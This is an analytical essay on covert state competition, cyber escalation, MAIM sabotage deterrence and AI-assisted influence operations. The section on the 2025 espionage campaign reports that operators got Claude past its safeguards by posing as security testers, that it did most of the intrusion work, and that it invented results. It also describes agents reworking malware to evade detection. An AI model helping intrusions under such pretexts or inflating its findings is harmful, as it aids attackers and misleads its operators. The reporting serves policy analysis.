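Nuclear powers that are afraid to fight each other openly can still fight in secret. During the Cold War they armed each other's enemies and, over Korea, shot down each other's aircraft without admitting it. One argument is that AI will push more competition between states into covert action. Whether that would make open war less likely depends on how secrecy limited earlier conflicts, and on whether it can still limit them when software carries out the operations.

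### Hidden sponsors and open secrets

Covert action hides the sponsor, while a clandestine operation hides the activity. A warehouse bombing is covert if the sponsor can hide its role, even if everyone hears the explosion. A phone tap is clandestine, and it stops being useful once the target finds it. An operation can be both. In an example from Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), a spy takes a job at a factory, damages the machinery and makes it look like an accident.

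Many operations that governments call covert are open secrets. *Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018) uses the term "implausible deniability" for cases where the target knows who is responsible but the sponsor won't admit it. From 1948, American policy required that the government be able to "plausibly disclaim" covert operations, yet newspapers reported on the CIA's training camps for Cuban exiles before the exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs in 1961.

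British officials were more realistic. In 1964 they separated "untraceable" operations, in which nobody could prove Britain's role, from "deniable" ones, in which ministers could deny that role to Parliament even if there was good evidence of it. One deniable operation was against Egyptian interests in Yemen, and President Nasser of Egypt knew enough about it to send the people running it a Christmas card.

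### Soviet pilots over Korea

In November 1950, Soviet pilots began flying MiG-15 fighters against American aircraft over North Korea. They wore Chinese uniforms, flew under Chinese or North Korean markings, and stayed away from the front line so that the Americans could not capture them. They were ordered not to speak Russian on the radio, but this proved impossible in a dogfight, and American listeners heard them. According to *Secret Wars by Austin Carson* (Arbitter, 2020), the air combat went on for two years, and American officials helped keep it secret. Lawfare says American officials kept the secret until Washington declassified a wave of intelligence documents about half a century later.

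The political scientist Austin Carson explains this silence in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) and his book *Secret Wars* (2018). Neither government wanted the war to spread. If Americans had learned that Soviet pilots were killing their airmen, many would have demanded retaliation against the Soviet Union. Paul Nitze, who then ran the State Department's policy planning, later said the government kept quiet because the public would have expected it to do something.

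Washington also learned something about Soviet intentions from Soviet secrecy. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* explains that a rival can read a covert intervention as a sign that the other side means to keep its involvement limited. This works only if the rival detects the intervention, so the secrecy Carson describes has to hide it from the public but not from the enemy government.

Korea is strong evidence that governments sometimes think this way, but weaker evidence that silence prevented a larger war. The two sides had other reasons for restraint, and the Americans might have chosen a limited response even if the story had become public. Hudson Institute's *Secret Wars* lists Carson's other cases as the Spanish Civil War, Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan.

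Secrecy did not stop the war in Afghanistan from becoming much worse, although the fighting stayed mostly inside the country. American aid to the rebels passed through Pakistan, and officials worried that the Soviet Union might attack Pakistan in response. In March 1985 President Reagan nevertheless approved more sophisticated weapons for the rebels. The goal changed from harassing Soviet forces to driving them out, according to War on the Rocks, but the administration still concealed some of its actions.

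Cormac and Aldrich find the same logic after the Cold War. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria that it suspected was a nuclear reactor, and did not admit this until 2018. Syria did not retaliate. Israel's silence made it easier for Syria to hold back, but Syria also had its own reason to say little, because complaining about the loss of a reactor would have meant admitting it had been building one.

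The target can also miss the message that an open secret is meant to send. Britain hoped that its raids in Indonesia in the 1960s would deter further attacks, but communication inside the Indonesian army was so poor that the raids did not have this effect.

### The stability-instability paradox

In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder described how two countries feel freer to fight at lower levels when each is sure the other could retaliate after a nuclear attack. Scholars now call this the stability-instability paradox, and Pakistan's incursion at Kargil in 1999 is a common example.

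The paradox requires leaders to be confident that a small conflict will stay small, but Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" works only if they fear it might get out of hand. Both ideas can't apply fully to the same crisis. Carson's theory offers a way to reconcile them by holding that small conflicts between nuclear powers are dangerous and that governments use secrecy to reduce the danger.

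Korea fits Carson's theory better than the paradox. The nuclear balance was not yet stable when the two sides fought in secret there, because the Soviet Union had tested its first nuclear weapon only in 1949 and could not yet be sure it could retaliate against the United States.

The paradox also complicates predictions about AI. If better tracking software made missiles and submarines easier to destroy, leaders would have more reason to fear that any clash could end in nuclear war. They might then avoid covert operations that they would have risked when their nuclear forces were secure.

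### Would AI favour covert means?

One argument is that AI will lead states to do more of their fighting in secret. Open war between nuclear powers is too destructive to be a practical way to compete, and no agreed rule forbids covert operations. AI makes these operations cheaper, allows a state to run more of them at once, and makes it harder to prove who was responsible.

Open war between nuclear powers will probably remain too dangerous for most purposes, but states won't necessarily turn to covert action instead. They can also impose tariffs, build up their forces or openly arm an ally. In Ukraine, Russia went from covert action to open war. It denied sending troops in 2014 but invaded openly in 2022, while Western governments announced many of their arms deliveries to Ukraine.

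Governments generally tolerate spying, but killing people on another country's territory is illegal whether or not the sponsor admits it. RUSI's *Covert Wars, Criminal Gangs, and the ‘New Threat’ Environment* describes a January 2024 case in which American prosecutors charged three people over a plot to murder an Iranian dissident. Iran's intelligence ministry had developed the plot and relied on hired criminals. Washington treated the plot as a crime rather than an attack by Iran, so the legal ban did little to deter the next one.

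Having few agreed limits might also make covert competition more dangerous without making it more common. In the Korean War, Soviet pilots stayed away from the front and American bombers stayed out of Manchuria, and each side could see that the other was observing a limit. Hackers have fewer limits of this kind, partly because breaking into a network to spy looks much like breaking in to prepare an attack. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* notes that scholars disagree about whether a state that found such an intruder would respond with force.

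That leaves the claims about cost, scale and authorship, where there is now some evidence from real operations.

### Speed, intensity and control

Covert cyber operations have achieved less than many people expected. Maschmeyer explains this with a trilemma between speed, intensity and control. Speed is how soon an operation produces an effect after it starts. Intensity is how badly the operation harms each target and how many targets it reaches. Control is the attacker's power over the target's system and over the effects of tampering with it.

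Hackers on a covert operation may want to work quickly, hit many targets, and keep control by avoiding detection and unintended damage, but each of these goals tends to come at the expense of the other two. Hackers who hurry have less time to study the system, so they make more mistakes and are easier to discover. Going after more targets raises the chance that one of them will notice. Careful hackers can keep control, but the work may take months. An attacker can therefore maximise at most two of the three.

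Even the makers of a slow and careful operation can lose control of it. Stuxnet apparently spread by accident far beyond the Iranian nuclear plant it was meant for, and an antivirus company in Belarus discovered it in 2010. The Morris Worm of 1988, a tool for mapping networks that its author meant to be harmless, disrupted much of the early internet.

Maschmeyer tested the theory on five major Russian operations against Ukraine and found that it held. He also distinguishes hacking from secret war, which matters for Carson's theory. A secret war can continue after the enemy discovers it, as the air war over Korea did, but a hacking operation usually fails once discovered because the victim removes the malware and repairs the flaw. The victim's silence therefore helps a hacker much less than American silence helped the Soviet pilots.

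Scholars disagree about how far the trilemma limits what hackers can do. Healey (2022) objected that it ignores several important factors. In reply, Maschmeyer (2022) argued that cyber operations become less attractive as the goal becomes more urgent and important. War on the Rocks attributes the slowness of US Cyber Command largely to its organisation, which it inherited from an intelligence agency that valued patience. If so, better software alone would not make the command fast.

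The technology imposes some delay, however. Jacquelyn Schneider told The Record that armed forces cannot keep a cyberattack in reserve like a bombing plan. Networks change constantly, and an attack that worked two hours ago may no longer work. Software that could study a network again within minutes would partly solve this problem.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic found that hackers were using its Claude model to break into organisations' networks. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts, warned the victims and worked with the authorities. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group went after roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers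 and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by itself. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from examining a network to breaking into it. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. The operators got past Claude's safeguards partly by claiming to work for a security company testing its clients' defences.

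If the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, each person could do five to ten times as much as before. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave a roughly similar estimate in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, saying the operation would otherwise have taken about ten people. But neither figure seems to include the work of building the system that directed Claude. People did that themselves, and Klein called it the hardest part.

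During the campaign, Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its results.

Outside experts had doubts about the account. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that it contained nothing defenders could use and described only techniques that existing tools could carry out. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated. Klein replied that the company had shared technical evidence privately. The 80 to 90 percent figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and nobody outside the company has published a check of it.

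Later cases suggest that the campaign was not a one-off. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that every class of attacker the company investigated, including criminals and a lone activist, now works in a similar way. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them connected with Ukraine's government or its drone suppliers. When security products detected the group's tools, AI agents rebuilt them until the products no longer detected them. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they do not show how common such operations are.

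| Limit | What AI seems to have changed | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours of work with minutes of human attention | Building the system still took skilled people |
| Intensity | Many more targets for each operator | The state groups stole data and are not known to have damaged anything |
| Control | AI can replace tools that defenders have detected | The model invented results, and its maker could see what it was doing |

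AI has most clearly relaxed the limits on speed and on the part of intensity that depends on the number of targets. It has improved control less. This is worrying because fast, large operations that are poorly controlled are the most likely to cause damage their sponsors didn't intend.

Greater scale also makes secrecy harder to keep. Suppose each target has a 5 percent chance of noticing an intruder, independently of the others. An attacker with one target is discovered 5 percent of the time. With 30 targets, the chance that at least one of them notices is

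1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79 percent.

To bring the overall risk back down to 5 percent, the attacker would have to cut the risk at each target to about 0.17 percent. In the 2025 campaign, one company could see the whole operation because every intrusion ran through its model.

### Who was responsible

AI removes a clue that investigators used to rely on. A difficult operation once pointed to a government, because few others had the skilled staff, but Anthropic says that sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind an attack.

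Other clues remain. Klein said that GTG-1002's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. Activity times would reveal less about a group that let its agents run all night. China's Foreign Ministry replied that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

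An attacker who rents an American company's model leaves a record on that company's computers. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found this so odd that she suspected the hackers wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington about what China could do. This would fit Cormac and Aldrich's account of covert action as communication. But the hackers took some trouble to disguise their purpose, and they may just have wanted the best model available. A state that ran a model on its own machines would leave no such record, which would make attribution harder.

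States probably do not need their role in a covert action to be hard to prove. In *Crisis of Secrecy*, de Buchet (2025) finds that better attribution has helped NATO respond collectively. The paper also finds that Russia has adapted by carrying out physical attacks that others can trace to it but that it still refuses to acknowledge.

Perfect anonymity would undermine the restraint that Carson describes. The United States knew it was fighting Soviet pilots, and could see from their behaviour that Moscow wanted to limit the war. A government that cannot tell who attacked it learns nothing about the attacker's intentions, and may retaliate against the wrong country.

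### How often cyber operations have escalated

The fullest count, in a Cato Institute study by Valeriano and Jensen, covers 272 known cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Only 89, or 33 percent, drew a cyber response within a year. Of those responses, 54 were minor, such as defacing a website. Most of the others were American operations against Russian or Chinese hackers who had repeatedly broken into American networks. Responses were rarely more severe than the original attack.

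The operations also achieved little. Only 11 of the 272, or 4 percent, seem to have won even a temporary political concession, and all of those also involved other forms of pressure.

These figures leave out undiscovered operations and responses outside cyberspace, such as sanctions. They also end before AI could do much of the work. The Institute for Defense Analyses advises readers to consider what the researchers designed their data and simulations to investigate. I would add that a record without a disaster is weaker evidence than it seems when each operation carries only a small risk. If each operation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to open fighting, there would still be a 76 percent chance that none of 272 operations did. With ten times as many operations, that chance would fall to about 7 percent.

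How much AI could weaken this restraint depends on why states held back. In *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, Borghard and Lonergan argue that a state that wants to retaliate may not have a suitable cyberattack ready, and cannot be sure what effect an attack would have. If that is why these conflicts stayed small, AI could weaken restraint by making attacks available when leaders want them. If leaders held back because they did not want a wider conflict, faster tools would make less difference. The data cannot separate the two explanations, because both predict few and minor responses.

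There is better evidence on the order of events. Schneider says cyber operations have tended to follow violent conflict rather than lead to it. In May 2019, for example, Israel and Hamas were already exchanging air strikes and rockets when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers.

### A way to release pressure

Covert competition can make war less likely by giving leaders a less dangerous option than a military strike. Valeriano and Jensen describe cyber operations as a release valve, and cite the attacks that hit Turkish banks and government websites after Turkey shot down a Russian bomber. Moscow's role in them is uncertain because the hacker collective Anonymous claimed responsibility for some attacks on Turkey that winter.

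The American response to Iran in June 2019 is a better example. After Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off retaliatory air strikes, and American forces reportedly attacked Iranian military computers instead. This let him respond without causing deaths that would have increased the pressure on Iran to retaliate.

The cyberattack eased tensions only temporarily. In January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, and Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases housing American troops. The cyberattack did not cause these strikes, but it did not settle the dispute either. Covert action gives governments time to settle a dispute, but they may not use it that way.

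### How silence ends

Covert competition can also lead slowly to open conflict if something, such as exposure, makes it impossible for the governments to go on ignoring it. The Soviet Union tracked American U-2 spy planes over its territory from 1956 but said little about them in public because it could not shoot them down. On 1 May 1960 it shot one down. Washington claimed that the aircraft had been studying the weather, and Khrushchev then revealed that he had captured the pilot. He also suggested that Eisenhower might not have known about the flight, which offered the president a way out. Eisenhower instead accepted responsibility, and a summit in Paris collapsed less than a week later.

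In both Korea and the U-2 affair, governments largely decided when the public would find out. In 2025 a private company, Anthropic, made that decision. Anthropic says it has a responsibility to disclose serious misuse, which is reasonable, since other potential victims need to know. But routine disclosure means Washington and Beijing can no longer count on keeping an incident between themselves. The 2025 disclosure seems to have had few consequences, perhaps because governments expect each other to spy. Disclosing an attack that had cut off a hospital's electricity would put leaders under far more pressure.

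Errors are more likely when AI carries out most of a covert operation. An AI agent ordered to copy files might shut down the system that holds them, and the victim would see only the damage. The sponsor could apologise, but only by admitting to the operation. Some sponsors would rather keep quiet and hope that the victim does too.

Finally, a victim may tolerate fifty intrusions and then decide that the fifty-first is too many. The attacker cannot know where that point is, and is especially likely to misjudge it if it takes earlier silence for permission. Secrecy also means that the public may not know what its own government has been doing. If Americans hear about a Chinese cyberattack but not about the American operation that provoked it, they will think the attack was unprovoked and expect their government to respond accordingly.

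## Sabotage of rival AI projects as a form of deterrence

A government could sabotage a rival's project to stop it from building an especially powerful AI system. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of such sabotage could deter states from trying to build one. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

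The argument for this kind of deterrence concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. A state that alone had superintelligence might invent weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. The rivals would not trust its promises to use this power peacefully, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of the system. They would therefore try to sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a government that expected this would not attempt it.

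The rivals would start by spying on the project. They could then secretly interfere with a training run, the long computation that produces a model, and move on to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres. As a last resort, they could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Escalating in steps is meant to give the other side several chances to back down.

### A forecast and a recommendation

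Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present MAIM partly as a description of the existing situation. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend this claim by pointing out that AI projects are vulnerable. The largest data centres are hard to put underground because of their size and heat, most AI companies have lax security, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt. Spies and military hackers also need little reason to target a rival's technology.

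Besides describing how states would behave under MAIM, "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that they discuss which projects they would not tolerate, agree on the steps of escalation, and let inspectors into data centres. Someone could accept the description but not the recommendation, expecting states to sabotage each other's projects but thinking such sabotage would be a disaster.

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has put numbers on the forecast. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down:

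0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 percent.

He describes the 25 percent result as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. But by his own definitions, the first two steps are enough for that delay, so its probability should be 42 percent. The 25 percent figure is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also gives in. His calculation also leaves out the outcome deterrence is meant to produce, in which the threat works and China never has to attack. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show that even someone who takes the argument for MAIM seriously can doubt that MAIM will work.

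### MAIM and mutual assured destruction

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Target of the threat | The attacker's whole society | The rival's AI project, at least at first |
| Timing | After a nuclear attack | Before the project succeeds |
| Visibility of the trigger | Radars and satellites can usually detect a missile attack | Progress is gradual and happens inside computers |
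| Certainty of the damage | Close to certain if enough weapons survive | Uncertain, and often repairable |
| Does striking first pay? | No, because the victim can still retaliate | It has to, or nobody would believe the threat |

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Michael Mazarr argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) reverses nuclear doctrine. The Cold War stayed cold because neither side could gain from a first strike, whereas MAIM makes a first strike official policy. A world that ran on MAIM would therefore lack crisis stability by design.

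Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on preemption instead of retaliation, but they don't think this counts against it. They argue that nuclear deterrence has survived even though its assumptions never quite matched reality, and that MAIM only has to last some years, until states can agree on something better. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. The comparison is not reassuring, because about five months after they made it, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States do.

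### Knowing when to attack

A government that wants to deter a rival AI project has to say, at least roughly, what would make it attack. Wildeford and Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no obvious point at which to attack. If the United States moves towards superintelligence in small steps, no single step may seem worth a war.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that introduced MAIM, proposes an intelligence recursion as a trigger for sabotage. In a recursion, a large fleet of AI systems would design the next generation of AI without human researchers. Hendrycks expects this to take months, which would give rivals time to notice and respond.

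Automation can also increase gradually. Suppose AI does 70 percent of a company's research in January and 95 percent in December, while a few people still approve the results. Rivals could argue for months over whether the company had crossed the line. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that a recursion is about the last point at which anyone could react. It might also move too fast for rivals to identify. MIRI would rather draw the line at making advanced chips or building very large data centres. Rivals could monitor these more easily, but some of AI's benefits would come later.

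Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague line can still deter. American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying how destructive, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. But a company that is gradually automating its research may not know that it is about to provoke an attack, whereas a hacker knows when he is about to black out a city.

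The attacker would also need good intelligence about its rival's project. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. Delaney is more optimistic, since China has capable spies and American companies have weak security, but he notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. China could therefore observe an American project accurately and still misjudge what it would lead to.

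"Superintelligence Strategy", which proposes MAIM, suggests that the threat of sabotage could persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it cannot see, and it would need the inspections to see it. The state could instead threaten unrelated targets until the rival let inspectors in, but the rival would regard this as blackmail.

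Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warn that such uncertainty could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's research for signs of danger. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence would cause this fear even without MAIM. Their point is fair, but a government that has publicly promised to attack under vague conditions is also under pressure to keep its promise.

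### What sabotage would have to achieve

Sabotage may only delay a project. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can go back to the last good one. MIRI estimates that even the Stuxnet malware affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. Companies can also move work to other data centres and rebuild damaged ones. Mazarr thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

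How much a delay matters depends on who is ahead and by how much. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States, so a six-month delay to American work would have erased the lead if China had kept working. But China would then have been using sabotage to win the race rather than to stop it, and Delaney expects the United States would probably escalate. He thinks China would be more likely to succeed if it offered to slow down as well. If both countries delayed each other equally, the gap would not change. MIRI reports that in tabletop exercises the two sides often sabotage each other and both carry on more slowly.

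RAND's researchers raised a further problem, which is that a government that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. So why not try? Suppose success is worth G, sabotage stops the project with probability q, and a government whose project is sabotaged suffers an extra cost C, such as wasted money or deaths in an air strike. Giving up is the better choice only if

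q × C > (1 − q) × G.

If sabotage works 90 percent of the time, it deters a rival only if being sabotaged brings a further loss, beyond the failed project, of more than one ninth of the value of success. If it works half the time, the further loss has to exceed the whole value of success, which "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, describes as world domination. The less reliable sabotage is, the more the attacker has to threaten something besides the AI project, such as the rival's economy or armed forces. A cautious government might be deterred by a smaller loss than this calculation suggests, especially if it feared losing control of its own AI.

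Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage would be useful even against a government determined to continue. That government would have to spend money protecting its project, which would slow its research, and it might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. These effects would be a more modest benefit than preventing the race.

The saboteur also has to worry about retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American threat as evidence that vague red lines can deter. But if the threat deters attacks on the power grid, it may well deter attacks on data centres too, which would make China's threat to attack them harder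 to believe.

### Secret weapons and public threats

A threat can only deter a rival that knows about it and believes it. Covert sabotage, by contrast, depends on staying hidden.

Suppose Chinese hackers have hidden malware in the computers an American company uses to train its models. The malware won't deter the company if China keeps it secret, but if China proves it is there, engineers will remove it. China could instead make a general claim that it can ruin the project, but Washington might think it was bluffing. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

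China could also demonstrate its ability by ruining one training run and privately admitting it. This would be more convincing, but it would invite retaliation and let the rival defend against the method in future. Threatening a missile strike doesn't reveal a secret method, since the rival already knows about the missiles and cannot disable them with a software update. However, a missile strike is also the option most likely to start a war.

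Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the victim doesn't need to know who attacked it, because a company has less reason to pay for a training run if it expects somebody to ruin it. That is true, but they also want to use early attacks to show a rival that it has crossed a line, and an anonymous attack cannot do that. Training runs also fail because of faulty chips and programming errors, so the victim might not realise it had been attacked.

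Secrecy may be more useful for creating doubt. Delaney suggests that China could hide malicious code in an American model, or just claim to have done so. The Pentagon might then hesitate to rely on the model in a war. But China could easily make a false claim, so the Pentagon would also have reason to ignore it.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

No government is publicly known to have attacked a rival's AI project to stop it from reaching superintelligence. The closest case comes from the 2026 war in Iran. On 1 March, the day after the war began, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another exploded near a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

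Amazon divides each region into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. In the Emirates, the drones knocked out two of the three zones. Several large banks and the ride-hailing company Careem reported disruptions. Water from the fire-suppression systems did further damage. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that some customers' data was permanently lost.

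Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether Iran had meant to hit the sites. The Revolutionary Guards later said they had targeted the one in Bahrain because it did work for the US military. Amazon declined to comment. An Air Force contractor said that sensitive military work stays in the United States, though some contractors' data might have been affected. The Guards' explanation does not cover the two Emirati sites, which suffered the direct hits. *Amazon can't restore US cloud infrastructure in Bahrain, UAE after Iranian retaliation* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV, presents all the strikes as retaliation. That spring the Guards also threatened Microsoft, Oracle, Alphabet and Nvidia.

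The United States was already bombing Iran, so a separate American response can't be identified. The reported Emirati response was defensive. According to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, officials have suggested building data centres underground and placing anti-drone systems beside them. The Emirates also relaxed its rules to let some organisations move their data abroad. More than six months after the attack, Amazon had restored only five services at each of the two damaged locations, and over 130 were still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain.

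The drone attacks partly support the case for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They put expensive buildings out of action for months, and the sites that train AI are usually larger and therefore easier to hit. The attacks may also have discouraged investment. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of a huge planned complex in Abu Dhabi, but people familiar with the project say it still has not signed a lease. Amazon and Microsoft, however, are going ahead with data centres in Saudi Arabia.

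The case is weaker evidence that MAIM would work between the United States and China. Iran was already at war, gave a military reason, and attacked ordinary cloud facilities in the Emirates and Bahrain, neither of which has nuclear weapons. Customers also moved their data elsewhere, as critics of MAIM would expect an AI developer to do. Delaney thinks attacks on American AI sites would seem less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan, and the Iranian strikes likewise came during a war. In a war over Taiwan, an American commander might not be able to tell whether China had hit a data centre to stop superintelligence or to disrupt the software that chooses targets for American forces.

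### Whether to protect data centres

The two camps give opposite advice on how heavily to protect AI projects like those planned in the Emirates. MAIM depends on AI projects staying vulnerable, so its proponents warn that a rival may see heavy protection as a drastic escalation. Delaney writes that a government that favoured MAIM might build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. It might also stop short of the highest level of computer security, so that rivals could see what was happening and would not need missiles. Weaker security would also help criminals and terrorists steal the models.

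Mazarr wants governments to hide, disperse and defend their AI infrastructure, and to promise not to attack anyone else's. He expects superintelligence to arrive slowly and unevenly, with no single breakthrough giving one country total power. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making AI systems more resilient, without trying to limit how fast AI advances.

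Mazarr's approach is safer if he is right about the pace of AI progress, because a government that can survive an attack has less reason to panic. But if one country could pull far ahead within months, protected data centres would leave its rivals with fewer ways to stop it short of war. Governments will probably protect their data centres anyway, since drones and hackers already threaten them. A rival that believed in MAIM would then have to guess whether a new underground site was a precaution against drones or the start of a bid for dominance.

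## AI-assisted covert influence and its effect on crises

Covert action can target people's beliefs as well as their computers. In covert influence, a government tries to change opinions or decisions in another country while hiding its role. In 1983, for example, the KGB planted a story in an Indian newspaper that American scientists had created the AIDS virus. Within four years, newspapers in dozens of countries had repeated it.

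Language models make covert influence cheaper. One person can now produce hundreds of posts a day, in languages he doesn't speak, and adapt them to particular audiences. He can also run false personas, invented people with their own accounts and histories, that answer replies. Software Plaza's *Claude AI exploited in global influence campaign using 100+ fake political personas* describes an operation whose operators tracked each persona's activity and changing political views to keep it consistent across platforms and languages. A troll farm would have needed many employees to do the same.

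### Campaigns that AI developers caught

Much of the public evidence comes from AI companies that caught customers misusing their products. According to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025), OpenAI stopped ten malicious operations in three months, four of them probably Chinese. The ten included hacking and scams as well as propaganda.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT. The reports described "cyber special operations" with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models running on the operators' own machines. The staff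 also forged documents and impersonated American officials to intimidate critics.

The companies' figures for output are more impressive than their figures for reach. Analysts often rate reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (an operation that never spreads beyond its own accounts on one platform) to 6 (one that prompts a policy response or a call for violence). The table shows ratings from OpenAI and Anthropic, including from a later OpenAI report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

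| Campaign | What the operators made with AI | Known reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese accounts criticising US data centres and tariffs | Comments and cartoons | Little or no response to most posts | 1 |
| Turkish company selling election manipulation in Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts, a fake news site, false dossiers | No sign that real communities took it up | 2 |
| Three Iranian state-aligned operations | Plans, personas and posts in six languages | More than 100 channels on Iranian platforms | 3 |
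| Russian operation in Africa | Articles and Facebook posts | About 3,000 followers on its largest known page, but articles on mainstream news sites | Low 4 |

The Russian operation got onto news sites with the help of an invented academic, "Dr Manuel Godsin". OpenAI found 53 articles under his name but no credible evidence that he exists.

Another Russian case suggests that the writing itself matters little. An operator linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. One got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827. Both tweets came from the same prompt, so the difference in views was probably due to the size of the audience, which AI had not supplied.

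Governments that own broadcasters already have an audience for AI-written material. Anthropic found people using Claude to write for Russian state media, and some of the material aired. During the 2026 war, Iranian operators attributed false claims to American research institutes such as RAND and wrote messages in the voice of a Revolutionary Guards spokesman. A forged official statement could be more dangerous than many anonymous comments because other governments follow official statements.

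A company can detect only operations that use its own models, so the known cases may be the careless ones. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in data centres and in its own reputation, and the Chinese accounts attacked both. However, it gave that campaign the lowest possible rating, and a company trying to exaggerate the threat would probably have rated it higher.

### GoLaxy

Researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with roots in the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. DiMolfetta reports in *Researchers detail new ‘gray zone conflict’ in AI-driven Chinese propaganda* that the company had built profiles of at least 117 sitting American lawmakers and more than 2,000 other political figures and thought leaders. According to Lawfare, GoLaxy's "Smart Propaganda System" collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles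 and generates personas. Lawfare also describes operations aimed at Hong Kong's 2020 protests and Taiwan's 2024 election.

GoLaxy disputes this. According to an opinion piece in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), a representative said the company focuses on business intelligence, and denied that it had developed a bot network or tools for psychologically profiling individuals, or that any government agency had authority over it. Defense One (2025) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control. The state may not need formal control, however, because the German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes a Chinese industry in which private firms routinely do propaganda work for the state.

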